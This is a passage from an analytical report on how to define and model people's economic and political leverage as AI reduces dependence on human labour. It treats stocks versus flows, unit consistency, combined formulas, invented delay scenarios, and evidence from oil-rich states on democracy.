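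People may lose power they never use. Hicks wrote that "weapons grow rusty if unused", and he thought that able union leaders would call a strike now and then to keep members in practice and remind employers what the union could do. Samuelson likewise thought that threats become hollow unless someone occasionally carries them out. If so, the union that never strikes can stay strong for some years but perhaps not for forty, because its members would have no experience of a strike and its employer might stop believing in one.

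Using power can also deplete it. Hicks observed that a union that has been on strike for two weeks is less able to last another five than it was to last five at the start. A strike drains the strike fund within weeks, but it may preserve skill and reputation for years. Neither Hicks nor Samuelson measured how fast an unused threat fades, so a modeller who includes this fading has to guess its time constant.

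### Capital and its services

Economists who measure machinery solve a similar problem by separating stocks from flows. A firm's lorries are part of its capital stock. The haulage they provide in a year is a flow, which economists call capital services. When OECD statisticians add up lorries, they give a ten-year-old one less weight than a new one because it can do less work. They describe the total as a measure of the *potential* flow of services.

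The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009) gets from this potential to the actual flow by assuming that services are proportional to the stock. If the proportion stays constant, the two grow at the same rate, so a 3% rise in the stock means a 3% rise in services.

This shortcut doesn't work for leverage, because a union may strike for 50 days one year and then not at all for twenty years, with much the same members and money throughout. A strike fund can also win a pay rise without being spent, whereas a parked lorry delivers nothing. The service a union's capacity provides is the concessions it wins, and days on strike are closer to a running cost.

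### Ratios and "rates" that are not flows

Some numbers look like flows because people calculate them from yearly figures. Labour's share of income, a poor measure of dependence in any case, is one flow divided by another. If wages are 12 trillion dollars a year and GDP is 20 trillion dollars a year, both the dollars and the years cancel, leaving 0.6. If wages then double while GDP quadruples, the share falls to 0.3. A model that treated the share as a flow would wrongly show a fall in what workers receive.

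The "delegation rate" in *The enrichment paradox* is really a fraction, and other research on AI uses the term in the same way. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares delegation rates across several tasks and finds them higher for travel questions than for grammar. These rates are shares of decisions that participants handed to the AI. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker chooses a delegation rate $d$ from 0, which means doing the work by hand, to 1, which means handing all of it over. (This $d$ is not the dependency ratio.) In one version of the model, partial delegation has a cost that depends on a parameter $\delta$, and if the worker's gain from delegating is $f$, the best choice between the two extremes is

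$$d = \frac{f}{2\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $f = 0.1$, the worker delegates half the work, and time appears nowhere in the formula.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026) gives an index of the share of each occupation's tasks that AI models judged AI agents could largely carry out. The index is 100% for contact-centre salespeople and 0% for people who wash and press laundry by hand. The paper avoids calling it a "rate". The index measures what people could delegate, not what they have delegated. A score of 100% doesn't mean that agents can do the job alone, since the models judged that agents could finish very few tasks without a human step.

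Someone who delegates 400 of their 1,000 weekly tasks has a delegation fraction of 0.4 and a flow of 400 delegated tasks a week. If the fraction rises to 0.5 over the next year, it is growing by 0.1 per year. Confusing these quantities can give seriously wrong results. If a modeller reads "a delegation rate of 40%" as a loss of 40% of human capacity per year, with no inflow, the capacity equation has a time constant of 2.5 years. The model would show only 14% of capacity left after five years, even if people had kept delegating the same 40% of their tasks and lost no skill.

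## What units leverage has and how the definitions can be combined

Checking units would catch the mistake of reading a "delegation rate" as a yearly loss. In the capacity equation, the fraction of the stock that erodes each year has the unit 1/year, but the share of tasks that people delegate has no unit, so a modeller can't substitute one for the other. Units also limit how a modeller can combine the dependency ratio with the stock of capacity in a single measure of leverage.

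### The dimensional-consistency test

Dimensional consistency is the rule that the units in an equation must match. Jay Forrester and Peter Senge included it among the 17 tests they proposed for system dynamics models in 1980. According to *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, Sterman later reduced the list to 12 in his textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000). An earlier summary by Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, adds the condition that the units must match "without the use of parameters having no real-world counterpart". Without that condition, a modeller could make any equation pass the test by multiplying one side by an invented constant.

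A modelling checklist from MIT OpenCourseWare advises people to check units, by hand or with software, before they simulate anything. isee systems' *Checking unit consistency* explains that the company's program warns about badly defined units but still runs the model. A model with inconsistent units can therefore produce smooth and convincing curves.

*Dimensional Analysis in Economics* (2018) argues that even the neoclassical growth model, a standard account of how economies grow, needs a correction to make its units consistent. *Unit Consistency, Generalized Inverses, and Effective System Design Methods* (2016) mentions the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 after one piece of software supplied figures in imperial units to another that expected metric ones. But the paper's main reason for checking units is that a mismatch is often a side effect of a deeper flaw in the design.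 In a model of leverage, that flaw would probably be that the modeller had two different ideas of leverage in mind.

*What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (2023) lists four building blocks of a model: stocks, flows, auxiliary variables and constants. The quantities defined so far include all four:

| Quantity | Building block | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency ratio, $d$ | Auxiliary variable | None |
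| Capacity, $C$ | Stock | People, or another stated unit |
| Inflow, $I$, and erosion, $C/\tau$ | Flows | People per year |
| Change in capacity, $dC/dt$ | Net flow | People per year |
| Time constant, $\tau$ | Constant | Years |
| Exercised influence, $F$ | Flow | Something per year, such as days of work withheld |

The capacity equation, $dC/dt = I - C/\tau$, has consistent units because all three terms are in people per year. Some programs can work out units automatically. In the economic modelling program Minsky, a user can enter GDP in dollars per year and labour productivity in dollars per person per year. Dividing GDP by labour productivity gives the number of workers, in people, and dividing that by the population gives an employment rate with no unit.

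### Three mistakes with units

Suppose a modeller defines leverage as the sum of a ratio $d$ and a headcount $C$, so that $L = d + C$. With $d$ at 0.6 and 15,000 engineers, leverage is 15,000.6. If AI then makes the engineers completely replaceable, $d$ drops to zero and leverage falls by 0.004%. If the modeller counts the engineers in thousands instead, leverage falls from 15.6 to 15, or by 4%. In millions, it falls from 0.615 to 0.015, or by 98%. These percentages differ only because the modeller counts the engineers in different units. *Dimensional Analysis in Statistical Modelling* (2020) gives the rule that quantities must have the same dimension, such as time, to be compared, and the same scale and units to be added.

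Another mistake is to set a stock equal to a flow. If a modeller writes $C = I$, the number of engineers equals the yearly intake, so a country that trains 500 a year has 500 engineers instead of 15,000. If the modeller measures intake per month, the same country has 42 engineers. When the intake halves, the profession halves immediately, whereas in the capacity equation it shrinks by less than 2% in the first year. Sterman calls expecting a stock to follow its inflow the "correlation heuristic".

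Multiplying the intake by the average career of 30 years would fix the units, but the resulting equation, $C = I\tau$, is true only in equilibrium. If the modeller applies it at every moment, halving the intake still removes 7,500 engineers overnight. An equation can have the right units and still be false, which is one reason Sterman wrote that no responsible modeller would be satisfied with a single test.

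Modellers can also go wrong by comparing decay constants that have different time units. Suppose that surgeons who stop operating lose manual skill at a rate of 0.02 per week and knowledge of anatomy at 0.05 per month. The manual skill fades faster, even though 0.02 is the smaller number, because a month has about 4.3 weeks and 0.02 per week is about 0.087 per month. The time constant is 50 weeks, or about 11.5 months, for the manual skill and 20 months for the knowledge.

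Rates of forgetting in studies of American industry are easy to compare wrongly because they cover different periods. Benkard's estimate for Lockheed is 39% a year, while Thompson's for the wartime shipyards is about 5% a month. A loss of 5% a month compounds to about 46% a year, so forgetting was slightly faster in the shipyards, even though the unconverted figures make it look about eight times as fast at Lockheed.

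Checking dimensions alone would miss this mistake, because "per week" and "per month" both have the dimension 1/time. Checking units would find it, but only if the modeller had entered them along with the numbers.

### What a plus sign hides

Many modellers sketch a system before writing equations, often as a causal loop diagram, in which arrows join the names of variables. A plus sign on an arrow usually means that the two variables change in the same direction. For example, a plus sign on an arrow from dependence to leverage means that leverage falls when dependence falls.

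This is correct if leverage is the dependency ratio, but it can be wrong if leverage is a stock and dependence affects only its inflow. For example, suppose a union has 40,000 members, of whom 5% leave each year. Employers tolerate its recruiters more when they depend more on their workers, so it gains $5{,}000 \times d$ members a year. With $d$ at 0.8, the union gains 4,000 members a year and loses 2,000. If $d$ drops to 0.5, it gains 2,500 and still grows, though by only 500 a year at first. It would start to shrink only if $d$ fell below 0.4.

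Richardson returned to this defect in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, having described it in a 1976 paper that the *System Dynamics Review* published in 1986. His example is a disease from which, for simplicity, nobody recovers. An arrow labelled "S", for "same direction", runs from the infection rate to the number of sick people. Late in the epidemic the infection rate falls, but the number of sick people keeps rising because each new infection still adds to it. Richardson argued that every feedback loop has at least one arrow with this defect, since every loop contains a stock and a flow that changes it.

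In *Validation of Causal Loop Diagrams*, Burns quotes a more careful definition from Sterman's textbook, in which a plus sign means that an increase in the cause raises the effect above what it would otherwise have been. By that definition, the plus sign on the arrow from dependence to the union's membership is correct. Ten years after $d$ drops to 0.5, the union has about 43,900 members, compared with 55,700 if $d$ had stayed at 0.8.

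Richardson accepted that such a definition works, but he thought it hid the real problem, which is that one variable is a stock and the other is a flow. Someone looking at the diagram still can't tell whether the union will grow or shrink. He preferred to draw the stocks and flows explicitly, or to box the stocks and let a plus sign also mean "adds to". Schaffernicht (2007), in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics*, went further and concluded that only experienced modellers should use causal loop diagrams and that teachers shouldn't use them at all.

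The gradual disempowerment argument is easy to draw as a series of arrows marked with plus signs, leading from less need for people to less influence for them. Anyone drawing it should first decide which variables accumulate, because the plus signs don't show this.

### Putting trust and organisation on a scale

Engineers and union members are easy to count, but capacity also includes what system dynamics modellers call soft variables, such as trust and morale. The Systems Thinker's *Modeling “Soft” Variables* argues that a model without soft variables is certain to be wrong, and that for many of them an experienced manager's rough estimate is the only data available. It suggests putting these variables on an indexed scale.

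A modeller can do this by dividing the variable by a reference level in the same unit:

$$c = \frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

If 30,000 workers in an industry are organised and the reference level is 40,000, then $c$ is 0.75. The people cancel out, so $c$ has no unit. Many mathematical functions need inputs without units. For example, $e^{-t/\tau}$ makes sense only because the years in $t$ and $\tau$ cancel, and Minsky requires unitless inputs for all its functions. The production function used earlier to compare dependence with labour's share of income also needs them, because if $h$ were in hours and $k$ in dollars, the formula would add a power of hours to a power of dollars.

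The meaning of $c$ depends on the reference level. For American private-sector unions in 2025, $c$ is about 0.25 if the reference is their coverage in 1973, but 1 if it is their coverage in 2025. If coverage then halves, $c$ halves with either reference, so the choice of reference affects whether unions appear strong or weak but not the relative change in $c$.

*Model Building with Soft Variables* (Hayward, Jeffs and colleagues, 2014) suggests keeping a soft variable's units and scale separate from its effect on the rest of the model, and applies the method to a model of riots. In a union model, for example, one module could score members' trust in each other from 0 to 10 and pass on only the share of members who would join a strike. The modeller could later rescore trust from 0 to 100 without changing any equations outside the module.

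A variable can pass the units test even if nobody knows how to measure it. Suppose a modeller gives a union 60 "trust points" and sets the reference level at 80. The points cancel and $c$ is 0.75, but that number is only a guess unless the modeller has a way to count trust points, such as a survey of members. Pluchinotta, Zhou and Zimmermann (2024), in *Dealing with soft variables and data scarcity*, describe how hard it is to put numbers on the intangible parts of a model.

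Removing the units also makes the test much less useful, because a modeller can add any two pure numbers without breaking the rule. The firm in an earlier example had a dependency ratio of 0.89 for a one-week stoppage and 0.26 for a five-year stoppage. The average of the two, 0.575, has consistent units but doesn't describe a stoppage of any particular length.

The same difficulty arises when people join two models. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) suggests that modellers could treat variables from two models as the same only if their units are identical. This would prevent someone from joining a model that measures leverage in strike days per year to one that measures it as a ratio, but would still let them join two models that use ratios and assume stoppages of different lengths.

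### Multiplying dependence by capacity

Once capacity is a pure number, a modeller could define leverage as the average of $d$ and $c$. The units would be consistent, but perfectly organised people whom nobody needed would score 0.5. People on whom everything depended but who had no way to withdraw, such as enslaved plantation workers, would also score 0.5. Both groups should score zero because neither has any leverage.

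Forrester and Senge's list includes a test that catches this. In the wording of O'Reilly's *Equation Formulation Tests and the Soap Industry Model*, each equation should make sense "even when its inputs take on extreme values". Multiplying the two quantities passes this test:

$$L = d \times c$$

Here $c$ is people's capacity to impose the loss that $d$ measures. This formula and the one for $d$ were both made for this report. If $d$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.5, leverage is 0.45, so people can credibly threaten to take away 45% of the output.

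This reading works only if the reference level is the capacity at which people could withdraw completely. Then $c$ can't exceed 1, and $L$ can't exceed the ceiling that $d$ sets. If the modeller used last year's capacity instead, $c$ could rise above 1, and people could seem able to take away more than the other side had to lose.

$L$ is a unitless auxiliary variable. One part of its definition, $c$, depends on the stock $C$ and so usually can't drop overnight, but another part can.

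An alternative is to take whichever of the two is smaller:

$$L = \min(d, c)$$

On this view, extra organisation is useless to people who already have enough to impose the whole loss that the other side faces. The table compares the two formulas with the average:

| $d$ | $c$ | Average | $d \times c$ | $\min(d, c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
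| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both formulas give zero leverage when dependence or capacity is zero, but when both are above zero, the formulas can give different results for the effect of automation. If capacity $c$ is 0.5 and robots reduce dependence $d$ from 0.9 to 0.6, the product falls by a third. The minimum stays at 0.5 because the workers' capacity already limited their leverage to that level.

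In principle, we could test which formula is closer to the truth by comparing a well-organised workforce with a poorly organised one after the same robots arrived in both. If the product is right, both should lose the same percentage of their leverage, whereas if the minimum is right, the poorly organised workers should lose nothing at first. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, so choosing either formula is a modelling decision without empirical support yet. Other formulas, such as $\sqrt{d \times c}$, pass the same tests at the extremes.

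A practical advantage of the product is that its percentage changes don't depend on $C_{\text{ref}}$, which is useful because reference levels for soft variables are partly arbitrary. Doubling $C_{\text{ref}}$ halves the product in every year of a simulation. With the minimum, doubling $C_{\text{ref}}$ can alter the percentage changes too. If $c$ is 0.8 and $d$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6, leverage falls from 0.8 to 0.6. With $C_{\text{ref}}$ doubled, $c$ is 0.4 and leverage stays at 0.4.

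A weakness of the product is that the loss may not be proportional to the number of people who withdraw. In the earlier production function with an elasticity of 0.5, output falls by 100% if everyone stops working but by only 9.1% if half of them do. A modeller who defined $c$ as the share of people able to strike would get 0.5 instead of 0.091. In a car plant where every car must pass through every station, the same definition would understate $c$, because a tenth of the workers may be enough to stop the line. It's safer to define $c$ as the share of the total loss that people can impose, although this is harder to estimate than the number of union members.

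The choice between the formulas matters more when dependence also affects the inflow of capacity, as it did for the union whose recruiters employers tolerated. With $d$ at 0.8, that union would eventually settle at 80,000 members. Suppose the industry employs 100,000 people, all of whom would have to join for a complete withdrawal, and the loss is proportional to the number who strike. Then $c$ is 0.8 and the product is 0.64. If $d$ halves to 0.4, the product immediately drops to 0.32. Recruitment halves too, so membership gradually falls towards 40,000 and the product towards 0.16. If leverage is instead the minimum of $c$ and $d$, it drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and stays there.

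## How long leverage takes to respond

The choice of definition also affects predictions about how leverage changes when dependence returns. An invented scenario shows how much those predictions can differ.

Suppose a country would lose 80% of its output if workers withdrew their labor, so $d$ is 0.8. At the start of year 0, firms switch on AI systems that can do most jobs, and $d$ drops to 0.3. At the start of year 10, a court bans the systems and $d$ returns to 0.8.

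### One fall and one recovery

If leverage is the dependency ratio ($L = d$), it drops to 0.3 on the day the systems start and returns to 0.8 on the day of the ban.

A modeller who thinks that leverage lags behind dependence can smooth the ratio instead:

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{d - L}{\tau}$$

Leverage now moves towards $d$ at a speed proportional to the gap between them. With a time constant of 8 years, it follows $L(t) = 0.3 + 0.5\,e^{-t/8}$ while the systems are running. It is still 0.74 after one year and has fallen to 0.44 after ten. If $s$ is the number of years since the ban, leverage then recovers along

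$$L(s) = 0.8 - 0.357\,e^{-s/8}$$

where 0.357 is the gap on the day of the ban. To reach 0.75, it has to reduce that gap to 0.05, which takes $8 \ln(0.357/0.05)$, or about 16 years.

In the combined definition, $L = d \times c$, a change in dependence affects leverage at once, while capacity adjusts slowly. Here $c$ starts at 1 and moves towards $d/0.8$, also with a time constant of 8 years, so people can sustain full capacity when $d$ is 0.8. On the first day leverage drops to 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Capacity then falls towards 0.375 and reaches 0.554 after ten years, which lowers leverage to 0.3 × 0.554 = 0.17. The ban immediately raises leverage to 0.8 × 0.554 = 0.44, and it takes about 16 more years to reach 0.75.

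Capacity may take longer to rebuild than to drain, as it did for the American air traffic controllers. If the time constant for rebuilding is 20 years, as in the last column of the table, leverage takes about 39 years after the ban to reach 0.75.

| Time | Pure ratio | Smoothed ratio | $d \times c$ | $d \times c$, slow rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
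| Just after the fall | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Year 5 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Just before the ban | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Just after the ban | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Year 15 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Year 20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Year 26 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

After the ban, the smoothed ratio and the product with equal time constants are identical. This is because multiplying the equation for $c$ by 0.8 gives the smoothing equation, with $0.8c$ in place of $L$, and the product is exactly $0.8c$ once $d$ is back at 0.8. A researcher who arrived in year 10 and watched the whole recovery could not tell which definition was right. They differ only while dependence is low, when the smoothed ratio is two to three times the product.

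### A ratio with a delay is a stock

Smoothing looks like a small technical adjustment, but it changes what kind of quantity leverage is. The smoothing equation can also be written as

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{d}{\tau} - \frac{L}{\tau}$$

This is the capacity equation again, with an inflow of $d/\tau$ and erosion of $L/\tau$, both in units of 1/year. Computing leverage in year 5 now requires its starting value, not just the current value of $d$. A modeller who says that leverage is "just a ratio, with a lag" is therefore treating it as a stock and needs to explain what accumulates.

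The leverage that the smoothed ratio measures can't be the ability to impose a loss. One year into the scenario, the economy would lose 30% of its output if everybody withdrew, but the smoothed ratio puts leverage at 0.74. For all ten years, the ratio stays above the ceiling that $d$ sets. Influence might plausibly remain at 0.74 if laws written when workers were essential still oblige employers to consult them. So might reputation, if employers haven't noticed that they could manage without workers.

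Smoothing also rules out overshoot. Morecroft (2025), in *Reflections on System Dynamics in 2025*, recounts an argument that Mass and Senge made in 1975 about rabbits in a closed field. As the field fills up, rabbits die sooner, until deaths equal births. The population then stops changing, and it stays there because births and deaths can change only if the population does. A model with a single stock therefore approaches equilibrium smoothly and cannot overshoot. Similarly, a smoothed ratio stops when it reaches $d$, so in the scenario it could never fall below 0.3, whereas the product falls to 0.17. Evidence would count against the smoothed ratio if it showed that people had lost more leverage than the fall in dependence alone could explain.

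The equation also makes leverage fall fastest at the beginning, but institutions don't always respond that way. A change in the law might have to pass through drafting, a vote and the courts before anyone feels it. A modeller can represent this by putting three stocks in a row, each with a third of the total delay. With the same average delay of 8 years, leverage is then 0.80 after one year instead of 0.74, and 0.66 after five years instead of 0.57. After ten years both versions give 0.44. With three stocks, an observer in the early years could easily conclude that there was no effect.

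### Delays in noticing

Leverage can also change immediately, but people can take years to find out. Morecroft distinguishes the actual level of a resource from the apparent level, which may differ because of reporting delays, error or bias. Managers can act only on the apparent level. In the simplest rule he describes, they set the correction by dividing the gap between the desired and apparent levels by the time they need to close it, so an error in the apparent level makes the correction wrong too.

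Let $P$ be the leverage that an employer believes its workers have. If beliefs catch up with a time constant $\tau_p$, then

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{L - P}{\tau_p}$$

Suppose leverage is a pure ratio and $\tau_p$ is 3 years. A year after the AI systems arrive, true leverage is 0.30 and perceived leverage is 0.66. The employer may keep granting pay rises that it could safely refuse. If $\tau_p$ were 8 years, perceived leverage would follow the same curve as the smoothed ratio. A yearly survey asking employers how much they depended on their workers couldn't show whether leverage was falling slowly or had collapsed at once without their noticing.

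A strike could help distinguish a delay in losing leverage from a delay in noticing the loss. If perceived leverage drops as soon as workers strike, the delay was probably in noticing. For example, an employer that hasn't noticed it can do without its workers will find out from a walkout in year 1, and perceived leverage will drop from 0.66 to 0.30 within days. But if workers still have influence because the law gives them seats on the board, they will keep those seats even if the strike fails.

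The distinction also matters for policy, because better statistics can shorten a delay in noticing but do not make it faster to train engineers or rebuild a union.

Statistics add a further delay because they are usually averages over a period. The next table gives the averages that an accurate annual indicator would show in the scenario. Capacity has its own column because data on it, such as membership figures, are easier to collect than data on leverage itself.

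| Year of the scenario | Pure ratio | Smoothed ratio | $d \times c$ | Capacity $c$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the fall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| First year | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Tenth | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Eleventh, after the ban | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

If leverage is a pure ratio, the indicator falls from 0.80 one year to 0.30 the next without warning, and anyone who waits for a trend will react only after the loss is complete. If the fall had come in the middle of a year, that year's average would have been 0.55, and the sudden drop would have looked like a two-year decline. With the smoothed ratio, the first reading is only 0.03 below normal. A statistical office might dismiss that as noise, but there would still be several years in which to react.

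The last column could mislead people most. Suppose the combined definition is right but the office tracks only capacity, by counting union members and qualified staff. In the first year, the indicator falls by 4% while leverage falls by more than 60%. In the eleventh year, leverage rises from 0.17 to 0.46, but the indicator hardly changes.

### What ten years of low leverage leave behind

On the pure-ratio view, leverage depends only on current conditions, so it returns to normal on the day of the ban. A temporary loss can still do lasting harm, because its effects on other things can outlast it.

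One way to measure the loss is to add up the shortfall over time. Leverage of 0.3 instead of 0.8 for ten years is a shortfall of 0.5 × 10 = 5 ratio-years, a unit like the person-year. The smoothed ratio gives the same total but spreads it over a longer period, with 2.1 ratio-years lost before the ban and 2.9 during the recovery. The product loses 8.7 ratio-years, or 12.9 if rebuilding is slow, because people's capacity is reduced as well as dependence.

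During those years, a parliament may have rewritten labour law, and shareholders may have sold companies to buyers who would never have got them while workers could object. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary people start with 60% of the country's productive assets and lose 2 percentage points for each ratio-year of shortfall. After the 5 ratio-years of the pure-ratio case, they own 50%. When leverage returns to 0.8, their share stops falling, but the return of leverage does not itself restore the 10 points they lost. Ownership is a stock, so they have to buy, tax or vote it back. Whether they can, or have crossed a threshold that blocks recovery, is a separate question.

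Ratio-years are a crude measure. Ten years at 0.3 and fifty years at 0.7 both add up to a shortfall of 5, but a government that wanted to abolish the right to strike would probably find it easier during the ten years at 0.3. A modeller who agrees can count only the shortfall below some lower level, or give deeper shortfalls more weight.

### When states found oil

No state has yet replaced its citizens with AI, but some have replaced tax revenue with oil revenue. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that a state is less responsive to citizens whose taxes it doesn't need, these states should have become less responsive, and the speed of the change should give some idea of the time constant.

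Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, compared countries by when they discovered oil and how much they found. He estimated that a discovery of 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq originally had, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below trend after three decades. The effect was larger where the oil was of better quality and cheaper to extract, as one would expect if profits drive it. In a column about the research, *More oil, less democracy* (Tsui, 2011), he gave the basic estimate as about 15 points, roughly the difference between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia at the time, and said that it almost doubles after accounting for geology.

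The column also reported that, among countries that were not democracies to begin with, the scores of oil and non-oil countries gradually diverged from the years of peak discovery onwards. This looks as if leverage is a stock that changes slowly. But an instantaneous change in leverage could also produce this pattern, because dictatorships rarely become democracies in any given year.

To see why, suppose, using invented numbers, that 4% of dictatorships without oil democratise each year and that finding oil immediately cuts this to 2%. After one year, 96% of the countries without oil and 98% of those with it are still dictatorships, a gap of 2 points. The gap is 15 points after ten years and 25 after thirty. Oil halves citizens' yearly chance of winning democracy at once, but the gap in average scores keeps growing for decades. Averaging over many countries can also turn sudden changes into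 a smooth curve when they happen in different years, for example if one country holds its first free election in 1985 and another in 1993.

Brausmann and Grieg (2023), in *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators*, looked at this yearly risk more directly and found that large oil and gas discoveries reduced an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30% to 50% and more than doubled the time he had left. In their model, government and opposition both invest in weapons, and a discovery makes the opposition wait longer before it attacks. This explanation concerns power to harm rather than leverage, since it has little to do with whether the autocrat needs citizens.

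### Does oil weaken democracy at all?

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with other lasting differences between countries. Saudi Arabia and Denmark, for example, differ in many ways besides oil. They assembled data going back to 1800, followed countries over time and found no evidence that resource wealth makes them less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight showed the pattern the theory predicts, and 19 showed the opposite.

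In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) re-analysed the same data and accepted the result for the period before the 1970s. Until then, they argued, a few foreign companies had kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments took control in the 1970s through nationalisation and new contracts. According to one study they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

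They also objected that Haber and Menaldo had compared many oil countries only with their own past. Oil producers did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil made much more progress. A researcher who doesn't compare the two groups could easily miss democratic changes that oil prevented.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the timing of the break supports the idea that a state's dependence on its citizens matters. Oil that was still in the ground, or controlled by a foreign company, did little to free a government from its taxpayers. However, they say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. The effect is also modest, as they estimate that oil income accounts for about 4.5% of the variation over time in the democracy scores of authoritarian producers since the mid-1980s.

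Their results don't distinguish leverage that responds slowly from leverage that responds quickly but has slow consequences. When they allowed five years instead of one for oil income to act, the estimated effect on democracy grew almost fivefold. If leverage and its consequences both adjusted within a year, the two estimates should have been about the same. A smoothed ratio with a time constant of 8 years would give an effect about four times as large after five years as after one. The example in which oil instantly halves the rate of democratisation gives a similar figure, about 4.4.

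Andersen and Ross mention another source of delay. Many oil states save money in good years and draw on it in bad ones, so a fall in revenue may not reach the budget for some time. These savings are a stock that the state holds, and its dependence on taxpayers stays low until they run down, so leverage itself isn't slow in this case.

The dispute has continued. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several measures of democracy and statistical methods, and found no robust long-run effect. The evidence for some effect in dictatorships since about 1980 seems stronger than the evidence against it, partly because what happens when oil runs out also suggests an effect.

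### When the oil runs out

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose oil production per person peaked and then declined for at least ten years. These cases are the closest historical parallel to the second half of the scenario, when dependence returns. Before the peak, the countries' democracy scores moved in line with those of the whole sample. Afterwards, they rose relative to the other producers' scores, by about 5 percentage points after five years, 7 after ten and 9 after fifteen. Government revenue started to fall a year after the peak.

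If the rise levels off at about 9 points, it was 57% complete after five years and 82% complete after ten, and both figures imply a time constant of about six years. This is a rough new calculation from their estimates, and the 95% confidence interval for the fifteen-year figure is wide, from about 3 to 15 points. The calculation also assumes that dependence rose in one step, but oil production declined over many years. That gradual decline accounts for part of the delay, so the response to any given change may have been faster.

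Pro-democracy protests and electoral competition began to increase around the peak and grew for six or seven years. Government violence didn't change for about ten years and then fell sharply. A single time constant for "influence" would average over these different delays.

The researchers considered whether an event such as a war or a coup might have both reduced oil production and changed the political system. Thirteen countries had such events near the peak, and the result held when the researchers excluded them all. Even so, the former boom countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

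Individual cases are harder to interpret. Tsui suggested in 2011 that the recent, relatively peaceful revolutions in Egypt and Tunisia might be connected to the countries' oil discoveries, which were modest and had peaked long before. But Egypt's army removed the elected president in 2013, and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021.

### Norway

Tsui found that oil had essentially no political effect in countries that were already democratic. Norway had been a democracy for more than 70 years when it found its oil, and he observed that it had not become less democratic since. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* reached a similar conclusion. For each of 12 countries that had an oil shock, it constructed a comparison from countries that had been similar beforehand but had no shock. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run than their comparisons,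 but those that started out highly democratic did not.

A pure ratio doesn't fit this case well. If leverage is $d$ and oil money reduces $d$, Norwegians should have lost leverage as soon as the money arrived, and some loss of influence should have followed. A stock that depends on $d$ fits little better. It would need a time constant of nearly 300 years, far longer than Norway had been a democracy, to move less than a tenth of the way to its new equilibrium in 30 years.

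More plausibly, the stock stayed full because Norwegian parties, courts and newspapers could already defend themselves when the money came. The inflow would then depend on the institutions already in place and only weakly on how the state was funded. This resembles Dierickx and Cool's point that a large stock is easier to add to than a small one.

A less hopeful explanation is that Norway's government may never have stopped needing its citizens. It kept taxing them, and even with oil money it still needed people to teach classes and treat patients. If so, $d$ barely fell, and we can infer little from Norway about a country where $d$ does fall.

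### Why oil is an imperfect guide to AI

Oil can replace a government's tax revenue, but the government still has to recruit soldiers and police. Andersen and colleagues describe oil rulers spending heavily to buy the army's loyalty. Soldiers can also refuse to shoot. AI might replace soldiers and police, which would save the ruler money and remove the risk of refusal. This suggests that AI could reduce people's leverage more than oil has.

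The mechanism may differ too. If oil weakened democracy by making taxpayers less necessary, oil per person should matter most, since a billion barrels would replace taxes far more easily in a country of one million people than in one of a hundred million. Tsui's estimates became less precise when he measured oil per person, and he suggested that politicians may care about the total. In his column he argued that rulers with a lot of oil have more to lose by giving up power. To the extent that this explains the effect, the delays found in oil states are not delays in the response to lower dependence on taxpayers.

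Democracy scores also measure something other than leverage. The index that Andersen, Hamang and Ross used combines the fairness of elections, the right to vote and the freedom to speak and organise. These are institutions, so in the combined definition they belong to $c$. If the oil studies yield a time constant at all, it is a rough one for institutions. The studies can't show whether citizens' ability to impose costs on the state fell as soon as the oil money arrived, because nobody measured that ability.

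Oil was also found in some countries and not others, so researchers could compare them. If every country had struck oil in 1975, researchers could not have seen that oil producers were falling behind a worldwide move towards democracy. AI may reduce dependence in most countries within the same few years, which would make a slow loss of influence hard to distinguish from any other global trend.

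## When lost leverage can be recovered

Citizens of some oil states gained influence after production peaked, because their governments had less oil money. AI won't run out as an oil field does, so people who had lost leverage to it would probably regain that leverage only if someone decided to use AI less. They would also need to have kept enough skill and organisation to benefit from that decision.

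### Three meanings of "irreversible"

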